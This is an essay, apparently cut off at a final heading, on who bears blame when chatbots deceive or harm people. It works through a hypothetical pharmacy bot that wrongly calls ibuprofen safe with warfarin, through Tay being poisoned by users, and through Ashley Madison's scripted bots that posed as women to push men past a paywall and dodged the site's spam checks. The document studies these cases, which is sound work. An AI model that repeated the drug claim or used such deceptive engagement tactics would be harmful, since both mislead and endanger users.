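# Who is responsible when a chatbot deceives or harms people: scripted bots and bots that learn

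## What it means to hold someone responsible for what a chatbot says

A chatbot is a computer program that holds conversations with people in ordinary language. Companies use chatbots to answer customers, sell subscriptions, give advice and keep lonely people company, and some of the replies are false or do harm. It is often unclear whom to blame, because one company may have developed the program, another may have released it to the public, and users may have taught it the words it now repeats. The person reading the reply may also feel that the program itself lied to her. Many writers think responsibility depends on how the chatbot got its words. The bots that posed as women on the dating site Ashley Madison, exposed in 2015, sent lines that people had written for them, while Microsoft's Tay, released on Twitter in 2016, took much of its language from its users.

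### Cause, blame, accountability and liability

The word "responsible" has several meanings, and Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (2021), complain that debates about AI rarely distinguish them. The plainest meaning is causal, while moral responsibility means being a fitting target of blame or praise. Duff, in *Legal and Moral Responsibility* (2009), imagines a visitor who knocks over a valuable Ming vase in someone's hall. If a child ran into him, or if the vase stood behind a door where he had no reason to expect it, he caused the breakage but is not to blame for it.

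Accountability is the duty to explain, justify and put right what happened, and it can exist without personal blame. Duff gives the example of a driver who hits a parked car. The car's owner will want an explanation before she decides whether to blame him, and she can fairly criticise him if he shrugs and walks off. If the steering failed even though he maintained it conscientiously, he is not at fault, but he still owes her the explanation. Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), adds that the person must answer to a forum, such as a court, a parliament or a journalist, which can ask questions, pass judgement and bring about consequences. By that standard, a company that publishes an apology but takes no questions has not yet given an account.

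Liability is a legal duty to pay compensation or accept a penalty, and it does not always require fault. Deborah Johnson's *Responsibility* gives the example of a company that must pay for the harm a defective product causes even though it did everything possible to make the product safe, which lawyers call strict liability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) summarises the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's warning that liability can displace accountability, because once a court has found somebody to pay, it no longer seems necessary to hold to account everyone else who contributed to the outcome.

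Some arrangements fall in between. Duff notes that under Britain's Misuse of Drugs Act of 1971, the prosecution need only prove that the defendant possessed the drug. The defendant can then escape conviction by proving that he neither knew nor had reason to suspect what it was. A legislature could similarly require a company to explain itself once someone shows that its chatbot did harm.

### Control, knowledge and foresight

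Philosophers usually hold that blame requires control over the act and knowledge of what one was doing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) illustrates the knowledge condition with the example of John, who presses a button on a wall. The button starts a treadmill that Mary is standing on, and she falls and breaks an arm. If John thought the button was a light switch, his ignorance seems to excuse him. Most philosophers think it does not excuse him if he threw away the operating booklet unread or ignored a warning sign above the button. His ignorance is then culpable, because he should have taken the trouble to find out what the button did.

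Philosophers disagree about how much a person must foresee to be responsible for a harm. Some require John to have believed that Mary might break her arm, while others require only that he believed somebody might get hurt. Nobody can predict every sentence a bot will produce after months of learning from strangers, but it is easy to predict that some strangers will teach it something false or vile. A company therefore has an excuse if it needed to foresee the exact sentence, but probably has none if a general expectation of harm is enough.

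Philosophers also disagree about when carelessness is blameworthy. Michael Zimmerman and others argue that John is blameworthy for throwing away the booklet only if he was aware at the time that he was doing wrong. This view would excuse a software developer who never thought about testing. Critics reply that people could then avoid blame simply by not thinking about what they do. The critics seem to have the stronger argument about companies, since a company decides what its staff look into.

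*Is That Social Bot Behaving Unethically?*, a column in Communications of the ACM on automated accounts in social networks, offers a more practical test. Under this test, developers are culpable for what a bot does if they ignored the industry's best practice in building and testing it. Those who followed best practice deserve "pity and pardon", but they remain accountable and must apologise, correct the fault and tell other developers about it. The test is harder to apply to a new kind of product, which has hardly any best practice to follow. The Stanford entry on computing describes a programmer who released one of the early computer worms, a program that copies itself from machine to machine, and found that it spread much faster than he had expected. His failure to foresee this was partly excusable at the time, but it would not be today.

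People use "responsible" both for whoever was at fault for a past event and for whoever must prevent the next harm. Donald Gotterbarn, a writer on computing ethics, illustrates the second sense with a programmer who was asked to make an X-ray device move up and down a pole to a height set by a technician. The programmer solved exactly that problem but never considered that a patient might be underneath, and the device crushed one. Gotterbarn argues that computing professionals owe it to others to think about such contingencies, whether or not anyone will later be able to blame them for the accident.

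Some philosophers go further and justify blame itself by its effect on future conduct. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* traces this view to Moritz Schlick and J. J. C. Smart. On this view, the right person to blame is the one whose behaviour blame would improve, so a company that responds to bad publicity would be a good candidate. The standard objection is that the same reasoning could justify blaming people known to be innocent, if blaming them did enough good.

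### Three ways of producing a reply

A scripted bot is a chatbot with replies, or rules for selecting them, that people wrote in advance. The classic example is ELIZA, which Weizenbaum (1966) describes in full. The program scans the user's sentence from left to right for keywords, some of which outrank others. Each keyword has rules for taking the sentence apart and rules for building a reply from the pieces. For example, if the user types "It seems that you hate me", one rule finds "you" and "me" and puts the words between them into a stock phrase to produce "What makes you think I hate you". If the program finds no keyword, it prints a remark without content or returns to something from earlier in the conversation. The keywords and rules form the script, which is separate from the program, so people can edit or replace it. ELIZA also had scripts in Welsh and German.

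A bot that learns from interaction changes its replies based on what users say to it after release. It may store users' sentences and reuse them, or adjust the internal numbers it uses to compute replies. *Lifelong Learning Dialogue Systems* (2020) proposes bots that learn facts, the meaning of new commands and conversational skills from their users, and acknowledges that some users may deliberately teach them falsehoods.

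Most current chatbots rest on a trained-then-fixed model. This is a language model, a program that learned from a very large body of text before release and whose learned values do not change while it talks to users. Those values, the weights, are often billions of numbers. To produce a reply the model computes a probability for every possible next word (strictly, for every word or fragment of a word):

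P(next word | text so far; weights)

The model uses the text so far to calculate probabilities for the next word, picks a word according to them, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the reply is complete. That text includes the conversation and usually a system prompt, which is a set of written instructions that an operator gives the model before the user's first message. A user can therefore influence the rest of her own conversation, but she doesn't change the model's weights. If the weights are all that conversations share, nothing she types affects the next customer's conversation.

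Developers keep a released model's weights fixed partly because training on new facts can make it lose earlier ones. O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026), in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, trained a small language model on twenty invented facts, one after another. After training on repeated statements of each fact, the model answered only 1% of questions about the earlier facts correctly, compared with 46% after training on varied examples. Testing is another reason. A released model's benchmark reports and safety reviews all refer to one exact version, and *In-Cell Learning* (2026) identifies the loss of that certification as the main drawback of letting a model learn after release. Providers do update their models, but centrally and every few weeks or months, according to *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026).

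Scripted bots and bots that learn are points on a range, and one product can mix them. *Tay is you. The attribution of responsibility in the algorithmic culture* (Suárez-Gonzalo, Mas-Manchón and Guerrero-Solé, 2019) points out that even Tay, the usual example of a learning bot, contained material by a staff that included improvisational comedians. *BlenderBot 3* (2022) describes a plan to collect users' conversations with Meta's research chatbot and their thumbs up or down, then train later versions on them, so users would shape the bot after a delay. *Neural Approaches to Conversational Information Retrieval* (2022) describes systems that log failed conversations so that human authors can teach the bot better answers.

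A newer hybrid adds a memory to a model with fixed weights, so the product as a whole learns even though the model doesn't change. In *Learning on the Job*, Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026) had a fixed model turn each finished conversation into a short written rule that it could look up later. On 97 simulated banking tasks, this raised the success rate to 1.6 times the baseline when the only feedback was whether the task had succeeded, and to 2.6 times when the system also received corrections. Automatic filters checked the rules before storing them, with no human review.

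### One false sentence, three chatbots

Suppose a pharmacy chain offers a chatbot, developed by a software firm, inside a messaging app. A customer who takes warfarin, a blood thinner, asks for something to ease her back pain, and the chatbot replies, "You can safely take ibuprofen with warfarin." This is false, because taking the two drugs together raises the risk of serious bleeding. She follows the advice and ends up in hospital. In every version of this case, the reply and the injury are the same, and only how the chatbot produces the reply changes.

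Suppose the bot is scripted, and an employee of the software firm typed the sentence after misreading a leaflet. She could have foreseen the harm by checking, and so could her employer. The firm or the pharmacy could have stopped it by reading the script before release, or corrected the sentence in a minute afterwards. Both gained from the bot, the firm through its fee and the pharmacy through lower staff costs and perhaps the sale of the ibuprofen. But if the script held only a frame, "You can safely take ... with ...", which the program filled with the customer's own words, as ELIZA did, then no one typed the sentence or saw it before the customer did, and the script's author wrote only a rule. Anyone who read that rule would still have noticed that it approves every combination of drugs.

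In the case where the bot learns from interaction, a group of pranksters repeated the claim about warfarin over a weekend until the bot began to pass it on. They wrote the sentence, knew it was false and could have guessed that somebody might act on it. The firm and the pharmacy did not foresee this particular claim, although they had good reason to expect false claims from strangers. The pranksters could have refrained, but they had no reliable way to remove the claim once the bot had learned it. The firm could have blocked learning on medical subjects or held new material until a person had reviewed it. The pharmacy could have switched the bot off. The companies benefited as before and also got free training material, while the pranksters got amusement.

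With a trained-then-fixed model, nobody wrote the sentence. The model generated it word by word, and it may not appear anywhere in the training text. The developer could hardly have predicted it, but could have tested the model on thousands of questions about drug combinations before release, and the results would have applied to the version the customer used. The pharmacy could have used the system prompt to tell the model to refer all such questions to a pharmacist, although the model might not have followed the instruction. Either company could have filtered the replies, and both profited from the model just as they did from the scripted bot.

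So "who wrote it" and "who could have stopped it" have different answers. The author is first an employee, then a group of strangers, then no one, while the firm and the pharmacy mostly keep the power to stop the sentence. But that power counts towards blame only if they knew, or should have known, that there was something to stop. This is much easier to establish for a script that someone can read from end to end than for a bot that changed over a weekend.

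### The parties who may be to blame

The pharmacy case contains all the usual candidates:

- the developer, whoever designs and trains the chatbot (the software firm);
- the deployer, whoever puts it in front of the public (the pharmacy chain), often but not always the same company as the developer;
- the users who shape the bot, such as the pranksters;
- the harmed user, whom others may fault for trusting a machine with a medical question;
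- the platform that carries the bot (the messaging app);
- the program.

More than one of them may be at fault. Writers on technology call this the problem of many hands, and their standard example is the Therac-25, a radiation machine that massively overdosed six patients in the 1980s and contributed to the deaths of three. Software errors, poor testing, a bad interface and weak follow-up of accident reports all played a part, and the investigators Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner found it hard to blame any single person. Many of those involved could still have acted differently, so this difficulty does not mean that no one was to blame. There is also a risk that the person closest to the harm takes the blame for a system they had little control over, as the pharmacist on duty might here. Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone".

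A harmed user's mistake in trusting a chatbot is predictable. Weizenbaum observed that people who typed to ELIZA credited it with background knowledge and insight that they had supplied themselves. A company that knows its customers do this is less justified in blaming them for trusting its chatbot. A platform normally does not help write what a bot says, but it can remove the bot, much as Twitter suspends accounts that attack people on the basis of race.

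Most philosophers do not hold the program itself morally responsible. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on computing, they argue that a program cannot suffer, and so cannot be punished, and that it does not understand the meaning of what it processes. Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders would still call a badly behaved program accountable, in the sense that people can modify or delete it. They compare programs to dogs, which we correct without holding them morally responsible. Deborah Johnson objects that this draws attention away from the people who built and deployed the program. Floridi and Sanders also use "accountable" loosely, because deleting a program does not give the customer in hospital an explanation.

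That leaves the people and companies. The software firm is bound to argue that it did not write the sentence and could not have predicted it. This defense would sound absurd from the maker of a fully scripted bot. But when the bot learned the sentence from strangers, some philosophers take the defense seriously and speak of a responsibility gap, a harm for which nobody had enough control or knowledge to be fairly blamed. Does a bot's learning move responsibility away from its maker?

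## The dispute over the responsibility gap, from 1996 onward

In 1996, Helen Nissenbaum warned that it is often unclear who is to blame when computers are involved. She was thinking mostly of ordinary software that follows rules written by people, and she believed that somebody is usually to blame but circumstances hide who it is. In 2004, the philosopher Andreas Matthias introduced a different argument, that learning machines can create cases in which nobody is to blame.

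### Nissenbaum's four barriers

Nissenbaum's *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996) took its idea of blame from the philosopher Joel Feinberg. A person is to blame for a harm if she caused it and was at fault, and she is accountable, in Nissenbaum's sense, when she steps forward to answer for it. Nissenbaum feared that with computers fewer people would step forward, some because they honestly didn't know whose fault it was and others because they preferred to hide. She named four barriers to accountability. In *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022), Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, including Nissenbaum, applied all four to machine learning.

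The barrier of many hands, familiar from the Therac-25, operates at several levels. No one person in a company makes every development decision, separate groups of engineers write separate parts, those parts rely on software from elsewhere, and the hardware may be at fault too. Machine learning involves still more people. A small firm can take a large company's general-purpose language model and adapt it to a narrow use, such as answering questions about medicines. Cooper and colleagues think the large company may be partly to blame for any harm if it never made clear what its model was fit for. They also point out that when users help build a system, others can shift the blame onto those users if the system later harms them. The maker of a bot that learns from its customers can use this excuse from the start.

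Nissenbaum also objected that people in computing treat bugs as "natural hazards of any substantial system", for which nobody takes the blame. The errors that count as unavoidable change over time. Once programmers have a tool that finds a certain kind of error, leaving the error in is negligence. Machine learning has made more errors count as unavoidable, because a statistical model is bound to get some cases wrong, and if it got every case right, experts would suspect that it had fitted its training examples too closely. Cooper and colleagues imagine a skin-cancer detector that is 94% accurate in tests. Its developers can dismiss each wrong diagnosis as one of the expected 6%, and if accuracy later falls well below 94%, they can call that a bug. Calling an error a bug may have been an obvious dodge in 1996, but Cooper and colleagues admit that the excuse is now more plausible for some machine-learning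 errors. The maker of a chatbot can use it for any false reply.

The other two barriers are blaming the computer and what Nissenbaum called ownership without liability. Nissenbaum thought that blaming a computer makes as little sense as blaming a bullet, which plays an active part in a shooting but has no intent to kill. People still blame computers when they take over tasks that a responsible person used to perform, and they are probably even more ready to blame a program that writes "I". Software companies own their programs and profit from them, but disclaim responsibility for what the programs do in terms of use that customers accept by opening a package or clicking a button.

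None of these barriers depends on learning. Cooper and colleagues trace them to how companies produce software and fit it into institutions, to the awe that surrounds computers, and to the economics of the industry. They regard tracing a harm back through somebody else's pre-trained model as a solvable technical problem. If they are right, the warfarin bot that learned from pranksters differs only in degree from the scripted bot. More people had a hand in it and blaming bugs sounds more plausible, but a patient investigator would still find someone at fault.

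### Matthias's argument

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, starts from how we divide responsibility for simple things. If someone uses a candle properly and burns her house down, she is responsible. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because candles don't normally explode. A user learns how a product will behave from its manual or, with candles, from common knowledge, and with that knowledge she takes over both control and responsibility. Sometimes nobody has enough control. If a technician on Earth steers a vehicle on Mars into a hole during a sandstorm, with radio signals that take twenty minutes to arrive, we do not blame him, and society as a whole absorbs the loss.

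Matthias then supposes that the vehicle can learn. It stores an image of each stretch of ground with a record of how hard it was to cross, and it avoids ground that resembles the difficult stretches. It still drives into a hole one day. The operator gave no command. The programmer can say that the method was sensible, that he implemented it correctly, and that the vehicle acted on experience it had gathered on Mars. Matthias gives similar examples of a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and leaves an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor, and a robot dog that learns that galloping saves its battery and then runs into a child.

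The argument behind these stories goes roughly as follows:

1. It is fair to blame a person for an outcome only if she had enough control over it, which requires that she knew the relevant facts and could have chosen differently.
2. A machine that keeps learning in use changes the rules it acts on, in response to surroundings that its makers and operators can neither foresee nor control.
3. So its makers and operators cannot predict or prevent its particular mistakes.
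4. So it is unfair to blame them for those mistakes.
5. There is nobody else to blame.
6. So learning machines do some harms for which it is unfair to blame anyone.

Matthias's argument depends on the claim that there is nobody else to hold responsible, though he does not spell it out. He also claims that modern societies cannot do without such machines, so giving them up is not a realistic way to avoid the problem.

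Most of Matthias's detail supports the claim about prediction. The programmer of a conventional program writes every statement, and anyone competent can read the program and correct it. Much the same is true of systems that store their knowledge as explicit facts and rules, even when they add new ones themselves. A neural network stores its knowledge in numerical weights instead, and people can find out what it has learned only by giving it test cases and watching the output. If the network goes on learning in use, even the tests lose their value, because the network keeps changing. A machine that learns by trial and error must also be allowed to make errors, so errors become part of the design. Matthias describes the programmer as changing in stages from a coder into a "creator of 'software organisms'".

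These distinctions match the three versions of the pharmacy's bot fairly well. In his view, the makers of the scripted bot are fully responsible. A model that is trained and then fixed is opaque, but people can test it and the results stay valid. His argument applies fully only to the bot that keeps learning. One of his examples doesn't fit this pattern well. He describes a program that looks for lung cancer in microscope images where no experienced pathologist is available. Its designers made it prefer false alarms to missed cancers. He excuses the programmer for the false alarms because the programmer chose the less dangerous kind of error and everyone knew the machine's limits beforehand. This excuse depends on the programmer's care and the warning given to users, so it would work just as well for a machine that never learned after it left the factory. It would help the pharmacy only if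 the customer, and not just the pharmacy, knew how often the bot was wrong about medicines.

The claim that there is nobody else to blame looks weak when the machine is a chatbot. Matthias says that as designers lose influence over a learning machine, its surroundings gain it. A Mars vehicle is surrounded by rocks and dust, but a chatbot is surrounded by people, and the pranksters who taught the bot that ibuprofen is safe with warfarin knew what they were doing. But suppose hundreds of customers had truthfully said that they took the two drugs together and felt fine, and the bot had generalised from their remarks. If there is a responsibility gap for chatbots, it is in cases like this, where nobody lied or could have guessed the result.

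His practical claim is also weaker for chatbots. A lift in a ninety-floor tower has to learn on the job, because a week-long conference on one floor can change the traffic. The facts about warfarin do not change with the customers' conversation, and the software firm could retrain its bot centrally whenever the medical guidance changed. Most current chatbots work with fixed weights, so a company that lets its bot learn from strangers has chosen to do so and cannot claim that it had to. It may have made that choice because the conversation is livelier or the training material is free.

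The claim about prediction is harder to judge, because a company can know how often its bot goes wrong without knowing when. Suppose tests show that a fixed model gives a false answer to one question in a thousand about drug combinations. If p is the error rate and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false answer in n questions is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 0.001 and n = 5,000, the chance of at least one false answer is more than 99%. The firm can be almost certain that some customer will get one, though it cannot say which. In a footnote, Matthias dismisses this kind of knowledge as no help with the question of responsibility, because a statistic is no guarantee against errors. He seems to dismiss it too quickly. Although the figure doesn't show that the firm controlled the reply about warfarin, it does show that the firm accepted a known risk on its customers' behalf, and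 people often blame one another for that. His point is stronger for the bot that keeps learning, because its error rate changes, and last month's tests may be worthless after the pranksters have spent a weekend talking to it.

### Whether the program can be the culprit

Matthias attributes the mistakes of learning machines to the machines themselves, which raises the question of whether a machine can take the blame. Floridi and Sanders (2004) partly answered this question the same year in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*. They argue that some programs are moral agents, capable of doing good and evil, even without free will, mental states or responsibility. On their account, an agent is interactive (it changes its state in response to a stimulus), autonomous (it can change its state without one) and adaptable (it can change the rules by which its state changes).

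For Floridi and Sanders, whether something meets these conditions depends on what one chooses to observe, which they call a level of abstraction. A buyer and a mechanic, for example, can both describe a car correctly and mention almost none of the same facts. ELIZA reacts to what the user types, but it does nothing between messages and its rules don't change, so it doesn't meet the conditions. A bot that posts without prompting and learns from the replies could. Models that are trained and then fixed are harder to classify. A customer who tells one to answer in rhyme sees it adopt a new rule, while an engineer sees the same weights applied to a longer text. The model is adaptable at the customer's level but not at the engineer's, so it might be a moral agent only at the customer's level. Floridi and Sanders can accept this because they think moral agency always depends on the level of abstraction.

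Floridi and Sanders treat morality as a threshold on whatever one observes. An agent is morally good if all its actions respect the threshold and evil if any action violates it. If the threshold for the pharmacy's bot were no dangerous statements about medicines, the warfarin reply would make it evil, however good its advice to everybody else. This test is a sensible way to decide when to switch a bot off, because nobody has to settle whose fault the reply was. It does not settle whom the customer may resent, and was not meant to, because they separate the morality of an action from responsibility for it.

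Johnson (2006), in *Computer systems*, argues that programs are neither moral agents nor morally neutral. She relies on a standard account of action, which requires an agent with internal mental states, an outward bodily event, a causal link between the states and the event, an effect on the world, and someone whom the effect can help or harm. She thinks computers plausibly meet all of these conditions except the one about mental states. Above all, they lack what she calls an "intending to act", which separates a man who shoots from one who has the same beliefs and desires and a gun within reach but does not shoot. Johnson locates human freedom in this intending to act. She considers the reply that some learning programs are not fully determined either, and answers that we cannot know whether their indeterminacy is anything like ours.

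According to Johnson, computers have a purpose that people built into them. Her example is a landmine that kills a child many years after a battle. Nobody intended the child's death, but the explosion was not a natural event, because a designer made the mine to explode under pressure and soldiers buried it in that field. She thinks the case is no different for a program that breaks into computers across the internet, plants a worm in them and learns which methods work best, because it learns as its designer programmed it to learn. If the designer and the user no longer know exactly what it does, that only means they are "engaging in risky behavior".

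This contradicts Matthias but doesn't quite refute him. Johnson's summary of the standard account includes the principle that we do not hold people responsible for consequences they could not foresee, and she grants that designers of learning programs set such consequences in motion. The designers would then seem to be to blame for taking the risk, but not for what came of it. Her examples also make the matter look easier than it is. Landmines and worms are made to do damage, so their designers and users can hardly object to being linked to it, whereas the pharmacy's bot is made to help people with back pain. Her scheme consists of a designer, an artifact and a user, and it is unclear who the bot's user is. The pharmacy put the bot in place, as the soldiers did the mine, while the customer is more like the child. The pranksters, who altered the bot after somebody else had deployed it, have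 no counterpart in the landmine story.

Suárez-Gonzalo and colleagues sort later writing on chatbots along similar lines. Writers in the tradition of Floridi spread responsibility over everyone who interacts with a learning bot, whereas those closer to Johnson assign it to those who design and manage the bot. Suárez-Gonzalo and colleagues draw on both views in judging Tay. They hold that everyone who interacted with it shares responsibility for what it did, but that only Microsoft must account for it. This distinction has some basis, because a crowd of strangers can contribute to a harm but cannot easily explain it to a court or a journalist.

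Véliz (2021), in *Moral zombies*, rejects the idea that programs can be accountable, but for a different reason. Philosophers of mind imagine zombies, which are exact physical copies of people but have no inner experience, and Véliz regards algorithms as functional moral zombies. In her view, they can be neither autonomous nor accountable, mainly because they are not sentient. A sentient chatbot would therefore remove her objection but not necessarily Johnson's, which concerns freedom. In 2026 Aboumohammadi Ardakan and Zakeri, in *A Study and Evaluation of the Mindless Morality Theory*, returned to Floridi's theory as a basis for attributing moral agency to AI agents. But even if Floridi is right, his kind of moral agent carries no responsibility, so it cannot close the responsibility gap that Matthias described.

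### Ignorance as a lapse

In *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents*, Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf (2008) asked whether a program that changes its own programming could become so autonomous that its designer is no longer responsible for it. They adopted Floridi and Sanders's levels of abstraction and imagined a program controlled by a table. At the user's level only the program's behaviour is visible, while the designer can see the table. They argued that if the table cannot be modified, the designer is fully responsible. If the program can modify the whole table, the designer keeps "strong moral responsibility", even if the program meets every condition that Floridi and Sanders set for moral agency.

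They also rejected the excuse on which Matthias's argument depends, that designers did not know what the program would turn into. Such ignorance, they wrote, "willful or unintentional, is itself an ethical lapse", and one shared by buyers, people who train neural networks and anyone who deploys the program. In 2011 the same three wrote that they would prefer artificial agents to be "boringly predictable". They thought the gains from programs that modify themselves did not justify the enormous risks, especially when developers poorly understand the self-modification and the people who trust the program cannot easily notice it. *Why We Should Have Seen That Coming* (Miller, Wolf and Grodzinsky, 2017) applied both passages to Tay.

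This is an incomplete reply to the argument that Matthias actually gave. If the software firm knew that strangers teach bots falsehoods and released its bot anyway, it controlled that decision and understood the risks. But Matthias was asking about a particular act of the machine, such as the reply about warfarin, and not about the decision to release it. To blame the firm for that act, we need a principle that philosophers call tracing. It allows us to blame someone for a harm she could not control at the time, provided that the harm came from an earlier choice for which she was to blame and that she could have foreseen harm of that general sort. The usual example is the drunk driver, who may be unable to brake in time but was able not to drink. Matthias concedes in a footnote that the maker of the lift might be responsible for the earlier choice to sell it, if the manual did not properly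 advertise the dangers, but he calls this "a different point" and goes back to the lift.

If tracing is sound, there is no responsibility gap when a company releases a bot carelessly, and releasing a learning bot to the public without filters, review or supervision is careless by almost any standard. Matthias's conclusion then holds only for companies that released their bots with due care. Such a company might have blocked learning on medical subjects, tested the bot every night, warned its customers and had a pharmacist read a sample of the conversations. If the bot still made a false claim in a form nobody had thought of, it is hard to see what we would be blaming the company for.

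Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf also ask too much here. If learning software by its nature prevents its makers from knowing how it will behave, and not knowing is always a lapse, then every release of learning software is a lapse, even if the bot learns only what its customers like to be called. They came close to accepting this in 2011, although they wrote of restricting self-modifying programs, not banning them. A more defensible rule would count ignorance as a lapse when the company could have reduced it at a reasonable cost, or when the possible harm was too serious to go ahead without knowing more. Under that rule, the drug advice would need far more testing than the nicknames.

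Suppose two firms release the same learning bot with the same lack of care. Pranksters find only one of the bots, which then puts a customer in hospital. If we blame firms for the release, these two are equally to blame, although only one has injured anyone. Philosophers call this the problem of moral luck, and it is much older than computers. Some accept that the firms are equally blameworthy and say that only their debts differ, since the unlucky firm has a victim to compensate. Others think the harm itself makes the unlucky firm more blameworthy. Matthias's argument is a bigger problem for the second group, because they want somebody to be to blame for the injury as well as for the careless release.

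When a lapse is shared, each party's share should depend on what that party could have found out and done. Otherwise it becomes another case of many hands, in which everybody is a little to blame and nobody takes responsibility. The pharmacy can ask for test results or refuse a bot that learns from strangers, but unlike the software firm, it probably cannot judge a neural network for itself. If "trainers" includes everyone whose words the bot learns from, then the customers who mentioned their painkillers were trainers too, and it would be absurd to accuse them of a lapse when they may not have known that the bot was learning.

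### Several gaps, or none

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argued in 2021 that writers had been treating at least four different gaps as one. Matthias was describing a culpability gap, in which nobody can fairly be blamed. A moral accountability gap exists when the people involved cannot explain to one another what a system did and why. A public accountability gap exists when officials cannot explain it to citizens, as might happen if a city's chatbot gave false answers about housing benefit. An active responsibility gap exists when the people who ought to prevent harm do not know it is their job, or lack the means or the motive to do it.

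Dividing the problem in this way makes learning look less important. Suppose the employee who typed the sentence for the pharmacy's scripted bot left years ago, nobody recorded who approved it, and each company believed the other was checking the medical content. Somebody is still culpable, so Matthias's gap is closed, but nobody can give the customer an explanation, and nobody was looking out for the next error. By contrast, a firm with a learning bot could log what the bot learned and from whom, and require a named person to review the logs. It might then be able to explain the warfarin reply in full, even if it was not to blame.

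Other philosophers doubt that there is much of a gap. Daniel Tigard denied in 2021 that new technology creates one. He thinks of responsibility as a flexible set of practices, including asking for reasons, resenting, correcting and demanding repair. When one of these has no proper target, another may still be appropriate. This is plausible in the pharmacy case, because the customer can demand an apology, a correction and her hospital costs whether or not anybody there deserves resentment. But Matthias was asking whether blame would be fair, and the existence of other responses does not show that he was wrong about that.

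In 2022, Peter Königs asked those who worry about responsibility gaps to say more exactly when gaps arise and why they matter. He tried to defuse several worries, including that leaving nobody responsible has bad consequences, and that it breaks the rules of just conduct in war, which on some views forbid weapons for whose killings nobody can answer. Only the first has an equivalent for a chatbot that recommends painkillers, because a company that expects to escape blame has less reason to test its bot. A legislature could deal with that through strict liability. The customer would still think that somebody ought to feel guilty, and whether it is a serious loss if nobody does probably depends on how many purposes one thinks blame serves.

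The original argument fits language models less well than people tend to assume. A model with fixed weights does not drift, so its developer cannot say that the product changed after delivery, as the maker of the adaptive lift could. Its answers are still hard to predict, because the same question can get a safe answer one day and a dangerous one the next. A developer could make the model always choose the most likely word, so that identical text got the same answer each time, but nobody would know what that answer was without running the model first. The limits on neural networks that Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf proposed in 2011 would therefore apply to most of today's chatbots, including those that learn nothing from their users. The developer's best excuse is the one that Cooper and colleagues describe, that a statistical model is bound to err sometimes. The fair response is to ask what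 error rate the developer measured and why it thought that rate acceptable for questions about blood thinners.

Products that add a memory to a fixed model come closest to Matthias's machines. One example is the system of Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem, which wrote rules for itself without human review. Such a product changes in use, as the Mars vehicle did, but its rules are sentences, and Matthias himself said that people can inspect and correct systems with explicit facts and rules at any time. A pharmacist could read through a list of new rules about medicines in a morning. If a company let such a bot store the rule that ibuprofen is safe with warfarin, it could truthfully say that it had not known, but it could have found out by reading the rules.

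## Ashley Madison, 2015 to 2016: scripted bots that posed as women

Ashley Madison is a dating site for people who want affairs. For years it ran bots that posed as women, and men paid to answer them. The company could not offer the excuse that Matthias gives the makers of learning machines, because people wrote the bots' lines in advance, and the bots sent them as planned and did not learn from users.

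Avid Life Media, a company in Toronto, owned Ashley Madison at the time. In July 2015, hackers who called themselves the Impact Team broke into its network and demanded that it close the site. The company kept the site open, and in August the hackers published records on more than 36 million customers, along with company emails and source code. Reporters mostly searched the customer records for well-known names. The journalist Annalee Newitz went through the emails and code instead, and later argued in *This changes everything* (2024) that the scandal was more about the bots and fake profiles than about infidelity.

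### How the bots worked

Newitz explained the code in Gizmodo's *Ashley Madison Code Shows More Women, and More Bots*, published at the end of August 2015. Each bot combined a fake profile, which managers called an "Angel" and engineers called a "host", with a program called an "engager". The host had photographs and a description like any other profile, but it did nothing until an engager took it over and sent messages in its name.

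Engagers followed rules about whom to contact. The programmers wanted a chat engager in every state or province that had a non-paying male member. They stopped the engagers from contacting gay men, apparently after complaints, and limited South African engagers to contacting members of the same race. They also exempted the bots from the site's own sweeps for spam. One programmer wrote in a code comment, "randomizing start time so engagers don't all pop up at the same time". Many men could receive messages every few minutes.

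An engager opened with a line chosen at random from a list, such as "u busy?" or "anybody home? lol". A plain "hi" appears on the list several times, probably so that it would come up more often. If the man answered, the engager could reply with a few longer lines, including an offer to meet him if they got on. Newitz could not tell whether the conversation went any further. If it didn't, the bots were cruder than ELIZA, which built its replies out of the user's own words.

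The bots did not need to be any better, because they only had to keep a man interested until he reached a paywall, which he soon did. Salon's *Ashley Madison's fembot fantasy* (2015) quotes a later article by Newitz that describes this step. A man with a free account could see that a woman had contacted him, but to read or answer the message he had to buy a package of credits for $60 to $290, and each further message used up more of them.

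The code also contained a separate bot program for men who had paid $250 for a "guaranteed affair". It seems to have chatted with the man, urged him to spend credits and then passed him on to an outside "affiliate", whom Newitz could not identify. The guarantee was a refund if he met nobody within three months. *The Rise of Speculative Devices* (Light, 2016), a study of the site, lists the conditions. Every month the man had to send at least 18 priority messages to members he had not contacted before, give five virtual gifts and spend an hour in paid chat. He therefore had to use well over half of his credits before he could ask for a refund.

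People made the profiles with some care. In emails that Newitz published in Gizmodo's *The Fembots of Ashley Madison*, managers reported 500 finished Angels for India and planned more for Japan, the Netherlands, Portugal and Hong Kong. An employee asked whether he could reuse photographs in different states. A colleague told him not to, because members travel and might spot the duplicates, and she wanted something personal in most of the profiles. The chief executive, Noel Biderman, had tried to have the process automated. In June 2013 he complained that the attempt had failed and said the company should simply hire people to write profiles in each language.

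The photographs often showed real women. According to *$17.5 million settlement with owner of AshleyMadison.com* (2016), the company took pictures from members who had been inactive for a year and cropped or hid their faces but not their bodies. These women had joined to meet someone, and the company used their pictures to sell credits after they left, but most discussions of the bots count only the men as victims.

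### Counting the bots and the men

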